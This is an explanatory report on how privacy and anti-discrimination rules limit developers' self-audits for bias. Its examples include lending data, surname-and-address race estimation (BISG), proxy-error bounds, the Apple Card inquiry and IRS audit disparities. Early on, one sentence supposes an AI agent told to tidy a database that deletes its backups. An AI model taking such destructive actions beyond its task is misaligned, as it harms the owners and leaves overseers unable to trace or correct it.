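# When privacy rules prevent developers from auditing their own AI systems for harm

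## What an audit for harm needs, and how privacy rules take it away

An algorithm audit evaluates an automated system to establish whether it harms people and, if so, who should be held accountable. When journalists and academics audit a system from outside the organisation that runs it, *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) calls this a third-party audit. In a first-party audit, a developer examines its own system.

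Developers have advantages over outsiders in auditing their own systems. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) points out that outsiders can usually do little more than feed a system inputs and look at the outputs, and some systems produce no public outputs at all. The team that built a system knows its components and the settings in which customers use it, and can test it before release. But the team isn't independent, and few companies publish the results of their own tests. The paper avoids the word "audit" for such tests because in other industries an audit is an official examination with agreed roles, and covers procedures and paperwork as well as results. The word is now often used more loosely, and in that sense a developer audits a system whenever it systematically uses records to check what the system has done to people.

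The harm may be that the system works worse for one group than for another. Barocas and colleagues cite a test of five commercial speech-recognition systems, all of which got far more words wrong for Black speakers than for white speakers. The harm may also be a safety failure, such as somebody using the system for fraud, or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own, using other software) doing something nobody told it to do.

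Finding each of these harms takes different data. To find worse results for a group, the developer has to know who belongs to it, which means holding a sensitive attribute, a personal characteristic such as race, religion, health or sex. To find a safety failure, the developer needs a record of what people asked and what the system did. One request for a polite letter from a bank is harmless, but four hundred from a single account, each naming a different customer, are probably a fraud, and only someone who can see them together will notice. Similarly, if an agent told to tidy a database deletes the backups, an owner without a log of its commands cannot tell whether the agent, a colleague or an intruder deleted them.

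Both sorts of record usually contain personal data, and that brings them under privacy rules.

### A lender that sees only 8%

Suppose an AI model decides the loan applications of 10,000 qualified people, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. It wrongly refuses 400 people in each group, which is 5% of group A and 20% of group B.

A lender with no record of who belongs to which group sees 800 wrong refusals among 10,000 people, or 8%, and may well find that rate acceptable. The overall rate doesn't show that one group fares much worse, and the smaller that group is, the less its errors raise the average. If group B made up only 500 of the 10,000 and still had a 20% error rate, with group A still at 5%, the overall rate would be 5.75%. Barocas and colleagues give the extreme case of a system that is right about all 90 members of one group and wrong about all ten members of another, yet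 is 90% accurate.

The remedy is to calculate the result separately for each group. Researchers call this disaggregated evaluation, though "group comparison" is a plainer name. It can use many different measures, but two simple ones are enough for lending.

- The *false refusal rate* is the number of qualified applicants in a group whom the lender refuses, divided by all the qualified applicants in that group. The 5% and 20% above are false refusal rates.
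- The *selection rate* is the number of applicants in a group whom the lender approves, divided by all the applicants in that group, qualified or not.

The two can give different results. If the example also includes 2,000 unqualified applicants in each group, and the model refuses them all, group A has 10,000 applicants and 7,600 approvals, a selection rate of 76%. Group B has 4,000 applicants and 1,600 approvals, a rate of 40%. A lender that made no mistakes would approve 80% of group A and 50% of group B, so 30 of the 36 percentage points between the groups reflect who applied. The lender could also close the gap without correcting its wrongful refusals. It could approve 1,440 unqualified people from group B, which would raise that group's selection rate to 76%, and still refuse the same 400 qualified people. Many of the new loans would presumably go bad. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork,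 Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists this among the ways to mistreat a group while the totals look fair. Choosing the group's members carelessly gives it a bad track record that seems to justify refusing it later.

The selection rate is still useful because it can be calculated from only decisions and group labels. The false refusal rate requires both of these and also knowledge of who was qualified. A lender rarely has that knowledge about the people it turned away, since they never got the chance to repay. Auditors therefore often start with a gap in selection rates and then try to find its cause.

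### Why leaving the group out does not help

Withholding a sensitive attribute from a model may not stop it from discriminating by that attribute, because other data can carry the same information. Dwork and colleagues raise this objection to what they call "fairness through blindness", also known as fairness through unawareness, which rests on the natural assumption that a system cannot discriminate by something it does not have.

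Suppose, for example, that the lender's model receives applicants' addresses but never their group. It refuses a quarter of the qualified applicants from one district and none from anywhere else. If 20% of group A and 80% of group B live in that district, the model produces the results in the table below.

| | Qualified applicants | Living in the district | Wrong refusals | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
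| Group A | 8,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 5% |
| Group B | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 20% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 3,200 | 800 | 8% |

These are the same figures as before. Within the district, the model refuses a quarter of each group, so comparing two neighbours would reveal nothing wrong. But Group B makes up half of the district's qualified applicants and only a fifth of all qualified applicants. Dwork and colleagues describe this as a generalisation of redlining, the practice of denying financial services to neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or are people of colour. The harm occurs whenever the group's share of the people cut off exceeds its share of the whole population, even if the group is not a majority of those cut off.

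The lender could find this particular fault without group labels by sorting its refusals by district, but only if it thought to check districts. With two hundred input variables, there are many ways to sort refusals. Some will look uneven by chance, and the lender still would not know which groups were affected. Often no variable is as easy to interpret as district. Dwork and colleagues discuss models that draw on months or years of a person's online activity, where signs of group membership may be scattered throughout that history. They cite a study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends, so deleting the field where he states his own preference would hide very little.

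*Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes a widely cited 2019 study of an algorithm that chose patients for a care management program. The algorithm did not use race, but it estimated patients' need for health care from their past use of it. Because Black patients had faced more barriers to getting care, they were less likely to enter the program even when they were sicker. The researchers could detect this because they had data on both the patients' race and their health.

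Sometimes leaving race out of an algorithm makes its results worse. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compares a risk score with and without race. The version without race underestimated Black participants' risk, partly because of racial differences in how fully family medical history was reported. Black people made up 66.1% of the half that this version rated as higher risk, compared with 74.4% when race was included.

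That result does not settle whether a model should receive a sensitive attribute, because the answer seems to vary with the disease and the data. In 2023, a panel of the American Thoracic Society concluded that doctors should stop taking race into account in a diagnostic setting where Black patients had gone undiagnosed. But an auditor can have the attribute even when the model does not. A lender can store group labels where the model has no access to them and use them only to count refusals. Even a good reason for withholding the attribute from the model does not justify withholding it from the auditor.

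### Three privacy principles and what they protect

The best-known privacy rules affecting such records are in the European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 5 sets out principles for all use of personal data, three of which matter most to an auditor.

*Purpose limitation* means that an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not then use the data in a way incompatible with those purposes. It protects people who share information for one purpose from having it used for another. The European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR*, a guide for companies, gives the example of a bank whose client has an account and a loan. The bank may use the client's data to check whether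 a better loan would suit them, but it needs their explicit consent to share the data with insurance firms.

*Data minimisation* means that data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. In the Commission's example, a car-sharing company may ask for a name, an address and a card number, and perhaps about a disability, but not about racial origin. This protects people because nobody can leak, steal or misuse a fact that the company never held. It can also protect them from discrimination. *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on a French case, explains why a railway did not need to make customers choose between "Mr" and "Ms" to sell them a ticket. The court considered, among other things, the risk of discrimination on grounds of gender identity.

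*Storage limitation* means that an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary" for the purpose. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022) shows the danger this rule addresses. In April 2018 Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database after a server fault. It fixed the fault but did not delete the copy. Nearly 18 months later, a well-meaning hacker accessed personal data on some 322,000 people and told the company. The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi the equivalent of about €248,000.

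None of these principles forbids an audit outright, because each depends on the purpose. The French railway wanted titles to personalise its messages, so the court did not have to decide whether a company may collect them to check if its fraud filter treats women worse. Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* explains that, in the Digi case, the court held that a company may copy customer data into a database for testing and correcting errors if this is compatible with the reason it collected the data. Compatibility depends on factors such as how the two purposes are linked, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect people and what safeguards exist. Statistical research gets more favourable treatment still. Under recital 71 of the regulation, in the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, organisations that profile people automatically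 should prevent discriminatory effects, which is hard to do without data that would reveal them.

So a developer that names auditing as a purpose from the start and protects the data has a reasonable argument under all three principles. But the GDPR separately bans processing "special categories" of data, such as race and health, unless an exception applies.

### How the evidence goes missing

Sometimes the evidence an audit needs was never collected. *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examines what happened after President Biden ordered US federal agencies in 2021 to look for racial and other disparities in their programs. Of 25 agencies, 21 named the lack of demographic data as a difficulty. Most of these programs are not AI systems, but disparities are calculated the same way. For disaster grants, the Department of Housing and Urban Development had demographic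 data only on successful applicants. In the loan example, that would be like knowing that 1,600 of 9,200 approved borrowers came from group B, but not how many from group B had applied. Without that denominator, neither measure can be calculated. When people seeking food assistance left the question on race blank, officials used to fill in the answer based on their appearance.

Evidence can also exist that the auditor is not allowed to use. The US Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal agencies from sharing records and from using them for a purpose other than the one that justified collecting them. One agency may have records of who applied for a benefit while another has records of their race, and no one is allowed to combine the two. That permission can change. The Social Security Administration links its records to population surveys, mainly with the Census Bureau, and has one of the few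 systematic approaches that Gupta and colleagues found.

Deletion is harder to undo than a failure to collect data or a restriction on access. A lender can start asking for group membership, and a legislature can open a locked database with its history intact, but nobody can audit past decisions from erased records. Harm tends to surface late, after complaints accumulate or a fraud comes to light, and by then a company that keeps data for the shortest possible time may have nothing left to examine.

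Auditors may also be left with partial data, which can be worse than none if they trust it. Zaccour and colleagues simulated this by training models on public data about 25,835 people on parole in Georgia and 221,702 low-income residents of New York State, measuring the racial gap on held-out data, and then measuring it again with less data. When they cut the sample by 70%, only 68% of the estimates, on average, stayed inside the range that the full data gave. With a true gap of seven percentage points against one group, more than a tenth of samples of 1,000 people, and a quarter of samples of 500, made the other group look disadvantaged. Removing unimportant variables did no harm, but losing a single important one could mislead an auditor who had to run the model on the remaining variables. *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), a summary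 for general readers, adds that incomplete data is more likely to make a disparity look too small.

Privacy protection did not always have this effect. When the simulated auditor received only tables of counts for each group, with random noise added to conceal individuals (differential privacy), the estimates stayed accurate with more than 5,000 people, even at strong privacy settings. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only counts, by gender, of right and wrong decisions from the tax administration's system for detecting childcare benefit fraud. Its analysis of those counts became evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

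### Caution, contract and law

Quite often a company's own caution has removed the evidence an audit needs, and in those cases its managers can act to restore it without waiting for anyone else. AI auditors writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, report that they often arrive to find a client's lawyers and data scientists at a standstill over how to test a model. Some clients had minimised their data so far that they could not tell whether the model worked reliably, let alone whether it was biased. The auditors advise companies to treat fairness as part of the purpose for which they hold data and, in some cases, simply to explain to customers why they need the information and ask for it. Managers still have reason to be cautious. *Fairness versus Privacy*, by Berendsen and Beauxis-Aussalet, argues that bias detection needs sensitive data, but warns that collecting it widely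 makes abuses such as surveillance easier and that inaccurate labels misrepresent the groups they are meant to help.

A contract can require a company to delete evidence even when no statute does. A business that sends confidential documents to an AI provider may insist that the provider keep nothing after it answers, a term known as zero data retention. The provider then cannot search that customer's past requests for misuse, however worried it becomes, unless the customer agrees to new terms.

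When the law prevents data collection, neither managers nor customers can remove the barrier. Gupta and colleagues examined ten large US agencies and found that legal barriers stopped four of them from collecting demographic data for some or all of their programs. Even an agency that is free to ask may need months to add a question to a form, since the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 typically requires approval from the White House budget office and a round of public comment. It can also be unclear whether an agency is legally barred from asking or is just being cautious. The US patent office does not ask inventors for demographic data because, according to Gupta and colleagues, no statute clearly allows it to.

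## US lenders that may not ask an applicant's race

Most US mortgage lenders must record applicants' race, ethnicity and sex, but lenders generally may not ask for this information when someone applies for a credit card, car loan or student loan. Both rules come from laws against discrimination. The ban rests on the same reasoning as data minimisation, though it isn't a privacy law in the usual sense, and it has the same drawback, since lenders cannot compare their refusals by race.

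### Why one law forbids the question and another requires it

*Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2019) traces the difference to the mid-1970s, when Congress was addressing two separate problems. It aimed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) at lenders who made unmarried women find a man to co-sign their loans. The act first covered sex and marital status, and Congress later added race and other characteristics. Regulators feared that a lender who recorded an applicant's race might use it against them, so Regulation B, which implements the act, bars most lenders from asking.

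The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA) addressed redlining, in which banks took deposits from older city neighbourhoods but made few home loans there, leaving residents without the loans needed to sell or repair their houses. No single refusal would reveal this pattern, so Congress made lenders publish figures on where they lent. Later amendments added the borrower's race, sex and income. When regulators decided that these data still could not demonstrate discrimination, they also asked for data on rejected applications and loan prices. If an applicant leaves the race question blank, the lender may guess from their appearance or surname. Anyone can obtain a version of the data without identifying details, so an outside auditor can find the number of applicants from each group, a denominator that many federal agencies lack.

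The Federal Reserve twice considered letting non-mortgage lenders collect data on applicants' race voluntarily. After its first proposal, in 1995, supporters pointed out that recording race had not made mortgage lenders discriminate more and had helped to expose biased decisions. Banks objected to the cost and warned that asking about race might deter minority applicants. The Federal Reserve left the matter to Congress. It made a second proposal in 1998 but dropped it in 2003. It repeated its view that collecting the data would lead to discrimination, and added that voluntary records would be patchy and hard to compare.

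Evidence from the mortgage market does little to support that fear. Lending to minority and lower-income communities rose significantly in 1992, soon after lenders began reporting race. Bogen and colleagues caution that the data may only have documented a change already under way.

Regulation B has an exception for lenders that want to test themselves for discrimination. They may ask about race, sex, religion and national origin if they tell applicants why, and government agencies mostly cannot obtain the results. But if the test suggests that the lender has broken the law, the lender must look for the cause and extent of the violation, which gives lenders that would rather not know about violations a good reason not to test.

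Even basic research is hard without such data. When Congress wanted to know whether credit scores disadvantaged some groups, the Federal Reserve had to combine a national sample of credit records with the Social Security Administration's data on race. Its 2007 study was the first to do this, and ordinary lenders could not do the same.

### How much is law and how much is caution

The rules differed in other industries. In employment, Bogen and colleagues found, federal rules required many large employers to record the race and sex of applicants and staff, and were based on the assumption that employers could calculate whether a hiring test screened out one group more than another. Health care companies collected the data mainly because they felt a moral duty to address very large gaps in health outcomes. Job boards, rental sites and social networks rarely got clear guidance, and many large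 technology companies neither collected nor estimated certain sensitive attributes. Whether a company could audit itself seems to have depended more on its industry than on how much harm its systems might do.

For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations, most of them at US technology companies, about their attempts to test systems for bias. Almost all said access to demographic data was a significant barrier. Their companies usually knew customers' gender and age. Outside employment, health care and parts of finance, few had data on race, and most of those without it did not try to test for racial bias.

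Participants in US consumer credit came closest to describing an outright legal ban on collecting data on race. Elsewhere, companies generally avoided collecting it to be safe, although few participants thought the GDPR entirely prohibited it. Legal and privacy teams weighed the need to measure bias against customers' privacy, and often turned down projects that required new data.

Much of this caution concerned discrimination law. If a company measures a gap and doesn't fix it, the measurement could become evidence in a lawsuit. One manager described lawyers weighing the benefits of testing against the risk that the results would leak or come out in litigation. Other participants worried about publicity, since customers might well be suspicious if a company already in trouble over data asked them their race. Some could not show that fairness work would improve their company's measures of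 success.

Compliance teams in finance estimated race from surnames and addresses, used the estimates to test each finished model, and sent the model back if the results looked discriminatory. The engineers who built the models never saw the estimates. One engineer thought this was partly deliberate, to stop anyone designing a model to pass the test, but it also left the engineers with little idea of what to fix. Federal law allowed optional surveys, but another participant said that very few customers answered them and that better answers could increase the bank's liability. Nobody tested for some kinds of discrimination. One participant said regulators did not enforce the rules against discrimination by sexuality because they knew the data was hard to get.

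Only four of the 38 interviewees worked in finance, and Andrus and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts, so the interviews cannot show how common each obstacle is. The fear of liability is still worth following up, because the liability has since changed.

### What the CFPB changed in 2026

In US discrimination law, *disparate treatment* means deliberately treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race. *Disparate impact* means applying a policy that looks neutral but harms one group more, without a legitimate business reason. A model that never receives applicants' race but refuses many people from one district would normally raise a question of disparate impact. Disparate impact does not require intent, so the main evidence is usually a comparison of outcomes between groups.

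The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency now in charge of Regulation B, removed disparate impact from the regulation in a rule issued on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts credit programmes designed for disadvantaged groups. The CFPB now holds that the ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to *12 CFR Part 1002*, its web page on the regulation. The law firm Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most opposed the changes.

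The CFPB had stopped looking for disparate impact even before the rule took effect. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by another law firm, cites a report to Congress that spring in which the agency said it was focusing on direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A lending model trained on thousands of past loans is unlikely to provide much direct evidence of intent.

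None of these changes allows lenders to ask about race, but they affect lenders' reasons for wanting to know. Liability for disparate impact gave lenders a reason to test their models and a reason to fear the results. The rule weakens both reasons, and it is too early to tell which effect will matter more. BLDS, which carries out statistical analyses for lenders, and SolasAI, a software developer, have a stake in how much lenders test. They joined two nonprofits in suing the CFPB in May, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). Both companies presumably expect lenders to do less testing.

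With that dispute unresolved, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October to stop the CFPB from abandoning the old protections. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) sets out their argument that the protections are at least as necessary now that lenders use AI. Rouzer was writing for the National Consumer Law Center, which helps represent the plaintiffs.

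Data collection has also slowed in the one area where Congress ordered more of it. A 2010 law amended the ECOA to make lenders collect data on credit applications from small businesses, including whether women or minorities own the businesses. A CFPB rule that took effect on 30 June 2026 does not require any lender to comply before 1 January 2028. The rule also narrows the scope of the data, according to the accounting firm KPMG. A grace period runs to the end of 2028, so full enforcement may not begin until 18 years after the law passed.

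### The Apple Card inquiry

The CFPB's rule interprets a federal act, but states also have their own fair lending laws. New York's regulator relied on both federal and state law when it tested a well-known credit card for disparate impact.

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019 and advertised it as more private than other credit cards. Goldman Sachs decided who could have one and how much they could borrow. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses share ownership of property. He blamed sex discrimination and added that customer service could not explain the algorithm. One of Apple's co-founders replied that his own wife had also received much worse terms than he had. Within days, the bank raised both women's limits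 to match their husbands'.

Comparing one couple's credit limits cannot show how the bank treats women in general, but the state regulator could obtain the bank's records. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 applications from New Yorkers, made between the card's launch and the first complaints. The department used regression analysis, a statistical method that can compare women and men with similar incomes, debts and credit scores. It also reviewed several thousand pages of records and interviewed applicants who had complained.

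The department found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or of disparate impact. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, for instance because only one had signed the mortgage. It did fault the companies' customer service and lack of transparency.

This is good evidence that the bank did not treat a woman worse than a man with the same credit record. It does not show whether women got lower limits overall. If wives tend to have thinner credit records because the mortgage is in the husband's name, a regression that compares people with similar records misses that part of the gap. The department acknowledged that credit scores can reflect past discrimination even when a lender uses them lawfully. It published no approval rates or credit limits by sex and did not explain how it knew which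 applicants were women, so outsiders cannot check how large any gap was.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

When an auditor has applications but no record of race, the usual US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with census figures on the race of people who share a surname, then adjusts the estimate according to where the person lives. With only two groups, B and W, the formula is:

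P(B | surname, location) = P(B | surname) × P(location | B) ÷ ( P(B | surname) × P(location | B) + P(W | surname) × P(location | W) )

Here P(B | surname) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group B, and P(location | B) is the share of group B's members who live in that location.

Suppose that 60% of the people with an applicant's surname belong to B and 40% to W. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 0.2% of all members of B and 0.05% of all members of W. Then:

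- For B, 0.6 × 0.002 = 0.0012.
- For W, 0.4 × 0.0005 = 0.0002.
- The estimate for B is 0.0012 ÷ (0.0012 + 0.0002) = 0.857.

The address raises the estimate from 60% to almost 86% because a member of B is four times as likely as a member of W to live in that neighbourhood. B residents may still be a minority there. If W were five times as large as B nationally, W residents would slightly outnumber B residents in the neighbourhood. The formula assumes that surname and location are unrelated within each group, which may fail if, say, families with a particular surname have settled near one another.

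Even when an estimate of 0.857 is correct, one in seven people who receive it belongs to W. This error matters much more for some purposes than for others. In 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department found that Ally Financial, a car lender, had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers. The CFPB had no record of who they were, so it used BISG to decide which customers should share an $80 million settlement. Bogen and colleagues report that some of the cheques went to white borrowers.

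Researchers have since applied BISG to tax records, and LinkedIn has used it to estimate the race of its members, so its errors matter beyond lending.

### How the estimates distort a gap

To measure a gap, an auditor needs to know only how often the lender refuses each group, not the race of any particular person. The auditor can set a threshold, such as 80%, count everyone whose estimate for a group exceeds it as a member of that group, and leave out people whose race remains too uncertain. Alternatively, the auditor can weight people by their estimates, so that a person with an estimate of 0.857 for B counts as 0.857 of a member of B and 0.143 of a member of W.

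Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants. Half have a 0.8 probability of belonging to B, the other half have a 0.2 probability, and these probabilities are exactly right. The lender refuses 20% of applicants in B and 5% of those in W, and nothing else affects its decisions.

The first half has 400 members of B and 100 of W, and the lender refuses 80 from B and 5 from W, for a total of 85. The second half has 100 members of B and 400 of W, and the lender refuses 20 from each group, for a total of 40. The auditor sees only the totals, 85 and 40. Weighting assigns 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 40 = 76 of the refusals to B and the other 49 to W. Each group has 500 members, so the estimated refusal rates are 15.2% for B and 9.8% for W.

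| | Group B refused | Group W refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| Estimate with a threshold | 17% | 8% | 9 points |
| Estimate with weighting | 15.2% | 9.8% | 5.4 points |

Weighting reduces a 15-point gap to 5.4 points, even though every probability was correct. It assigns 80% of the refusals in the first half to B because 80% of the applicants in that half belong to B. But 80 of the 85 people refused there, or 94%, belonged to B.

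Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, derived the general rule for this error. With enough data,

weighted estimate − true rate = −(average covariance between group membership and outcome among people with the same proxy data) ÷ (the group's share of the population)

In the example, the covariance between belonging to B and being refused is 0.8 × 0.2 × 15 = 2.4 percentage points in each half. Dividing this by B's share of the population, 0.5, gives 4.8 points, which is how far the estimate for B falls below 20%. The estimate for W is too high by the same amount.

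If the lender treats the two groups alike within each location, the covariance is zero and the error disappears. The imaginary lender that refused a quarter of the qualified applicants from one district and none from anywhere else did this. Half of the qualified applicants in that district belonged to the smaller group, so weighting would correctly assign it half of the 800 refusals. An auditor who used a threshold would place nobody in that group, because no applicant in any district had a better than even chance of belonging to it. Weighted estimates therefore measure redlining well but are bad at measuring unequal treatment of neighbours.

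Thresholds can also exaggerate a gap. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood, where 70 of 100 residents belong to the advantaged group, and nobody in a poor one, where 30 of 100 do. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the other group. An auditor using a 50% threshold would put everyone in the rich neighbourhood in the advantaged group and everyone in the poor one in the other group, and so would report rates of 100% and 0%. Weighting gives the correct gap of 40 points.

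Chen and colleagues tested the methods on about 17 million real mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. Because HMDA requires lenders to report race, they could compare their estimates with applicants' own answers, which would be impossible for most other consumer loans. The public data omit surnames, so they estimated race from census tract, a small local area, and did not test the full BISG method.

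Thresholds overestimated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, mainly because they underestimated how often lenders approved Black and Hispanic people. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the error and left 63% of applicants unclassified, up from 6.5%. Weighting underestimated the same gaps because most people lived in areas where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, weighting underestimated the gap only slightly, while a threshold could overestimate or underestimate it.

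The direction of these errors depends on where people live and how lenders treat neighbours, so a pattern found in mortgages may not hold for car loans. An auditor needs to know the race of at least some borrowers to check whether it does and correct for the errors.

### What the data can and cannot rule out

Two members of that team went on to ask how much an auditor can conclude without assuming anything about how lenders treat neighbours. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, proved that proxy data generally cannot determine the gap. They can only limit it to a range. Among people with the same proxy data, the share who both belong to B and receive a refusal must satisfy:

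max(0, P(B) + P(refusal) − 1) ≤ P(B and refusal) ≤ min(P(B), P(refusal))

For the first half of the 1,000 imaginary applicants, P(B) is 0.8 and P(refusal) is 0.17. The lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 0.17, so anywhere from none to all of the 85 refused people could belong to B. The same is true of the 40 people refused in the second half. If all 125 refused people belonged to B, the refusal rate would be 25% for B and zero for W. If they all belonged to W, the rates would be reversed. The possible gap therefore runs from 25 points against B to 25 points against W, a range that includes the true gap of 15 points. More applicants would not narrow the range, because the auditor still would not know which of the refused people belonged to B.

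Kallus and colleagues calculated such ranges for 14,903 mortgage applications from people with incomes of up to $100,000, using county, income or both as proxies. Every range contained the true gap, but all were wide, and the researchers could not rule out a gap of zero. BISG would presumably have produced narrower ranges, because a county is a much cruder proxy than a surname combined with a neighbourhood.

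The researchers also narrowed the range by assuming that the racial mix of approved and refused applicants changes only gradually with income. Under this assumption, the income data indicated that lenders approved white applicants more often than Black applicants or about equally often, but did not establish the size of any gap. An auditor has to justify such an assumption, which a lender accused of discrimination has strong reason to dispute.

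A better proxy can produce a clear result without extra assumptions. The same researchers examined an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, using data on 4,891 patients. Certain gene variants are closely linked both to race and to the dose a patient needs. When the researchers used these variants as the proxy, the range of possible disparities excluded zero. Among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to recommend one for Asian patients than for others. But an auditor with a proxy that informative may learn almost as much about each person's race as they would by asking.

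## US tax audits and the race data the tax agency did not have

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, and it chooses which returns to audit without considering race or where a taxpayer lives. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the IRS nevertheless audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Economists from the IRS and the Treasury Department worked on the study with university researchers, and a first version appeared in January 2023. The study was itself an audit of the system that chose which tax returns the IRS would check.

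### How the IRS chose returns

Most of the gap was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and middle incomes. If the credit exceeds the tax a person owes, the government pays them the difference. About 31 million households receive the credit, which costs $64 billion a year. Parents and other relatives can claim more if a child lives with them for over half the year, but the rules are complicated, and about a quarter of the money is paid in error. In 1997 House Republicans agreed to keep funding the credit in exchange for tougher enforcement.

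In 2014 the IRS used a program called the Dependent Database to pick about three-quarters of the Earned Income Tax Credit returns it audited. The program applies rules and risk scores to each return, drawing on other government records such as children's birth records and custody rulings. No human examiner reviewed its selections. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, classed the program as a "first-wave" AI system, according to FedScoop's *IRS's AI system to flag returns for audit may include unintended bias*. The GAO found no evidence that the IRS had comprehensively reviewed the program's rules and filters.

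The IRS conducts 94% of EITC audits by mail and begins about two-thirds of them before it pays the refund. In those cases, the family waits for the money while it gathers documents, and the IRS generally rejects the claim if the family misses the deadline. An audit can therefore be costly for a low-income household even when its return is correct.

### What 148 million returns showed

Elzayn and colleagues had anonymised data on about 148 million tax returns for 2014. The IRS had audited 780,627 of them, not counting a small number chosen at random for research. The researchers estimated each taxpayer's race with a version of BISG that uses first names as well as surnames and addresses. They used mortgage applications to find the racial makeup of people with each first name.

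They then calculated the gap in two ways, using the weighting method that Chen and colleagues had tested on mortgages and using a regression. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| | Overall audit rate | Gap, by weighting | Gap, by regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| All taxpayers | 0.53% | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| EITC claimants | 1.44% | 1.95 | 2.89 |
| Everyone else | 0.31% | 0.10 | 0.18 |

By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others. Results were similar for other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

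Only about a fifth of the gap arose because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often and the IRS audits claimants more often. Between 70% and 73% came from racial differences in audit rates among EITC claimants, although this share ranges from 32% to 83% under other ways of dividing the total. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* cites an academic estimate that 78% of the gap is due to EITC audits. The gap was widest among unmarried men who claimed dependents, with an audit rate more than four percentage points higher for Black men than for other men.

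### How two wrong estimates can bracket the right one

On the tax data, the assumption-free method of Kallus and colleagues gave a range too wide to show which group the IRS audited more. Elzayn and colleagues got a narrower range by making and checking assumptions about the direction of the errors.

The imaginary lender with 1,000 applicants shows how this works. It refused 17% of the applicants who had a 0.8 probability of belonging to group B and 8% of those who had a 0.2 probability. Weighting put the gap at 5.4 points, when the true gap was 15. A regression instead fits a straight line through the two refusal rates and extends it to people who certainly belong to B and people who certainly don't. The slope of the line is the estimated gap:

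(17% − 8%) ÷ (0.8 − 0.2) = 15 points

This is exactly right, because the lender refused 20% of B and 5% of W in both halves. Surnames and addresses were connected with its decisions only as clues to the applicant's group.

Another lender might ignore group and refuse 17% of everyone in the first half and 8% of everyone in the second. The auditor would see the same totals as before, 85 refusals and 40, but the true refusal rates would be 15.2% for B and 9.8% for W, a gap of 5.4 points. Weighting gives exactly this gap. The slope is almost three times as large because it attributes to group membership a difference that comes from where people live. If a lender treats both B applicants and residents of B neighbourhoods worse, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

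Elzayn and colleagues proved the general rule. With enough data and accurate probabilities,

weighted gap = true gap − (average covariance between race and audits among people with the same estimated probability) ÷ (variance of race)

regression slope = true gap + (average covariance between estimated probability and audits among people of the same race) ÷ (variance of estimated probability)

Here race is 1 for a Black taxpayer and 0 for anyone else. The true value lies between the two estimates if both covariances are positive. This requires that the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black, and that, within each race, it audits people with higher estimated probabilities more often. If both covariances are negative, the true value still lies between the estimates, but the lower bound becomes the upper bound and vice versa.

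Both conditions are plausible for tax audits. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and unmarried claimants probably face a higher risk of audit. Names and addresses only partly capture this risk. Some research also finds that Black people with more distinctively Black names have lower incomes, and the IRS audits poorer people more in part of the income range.

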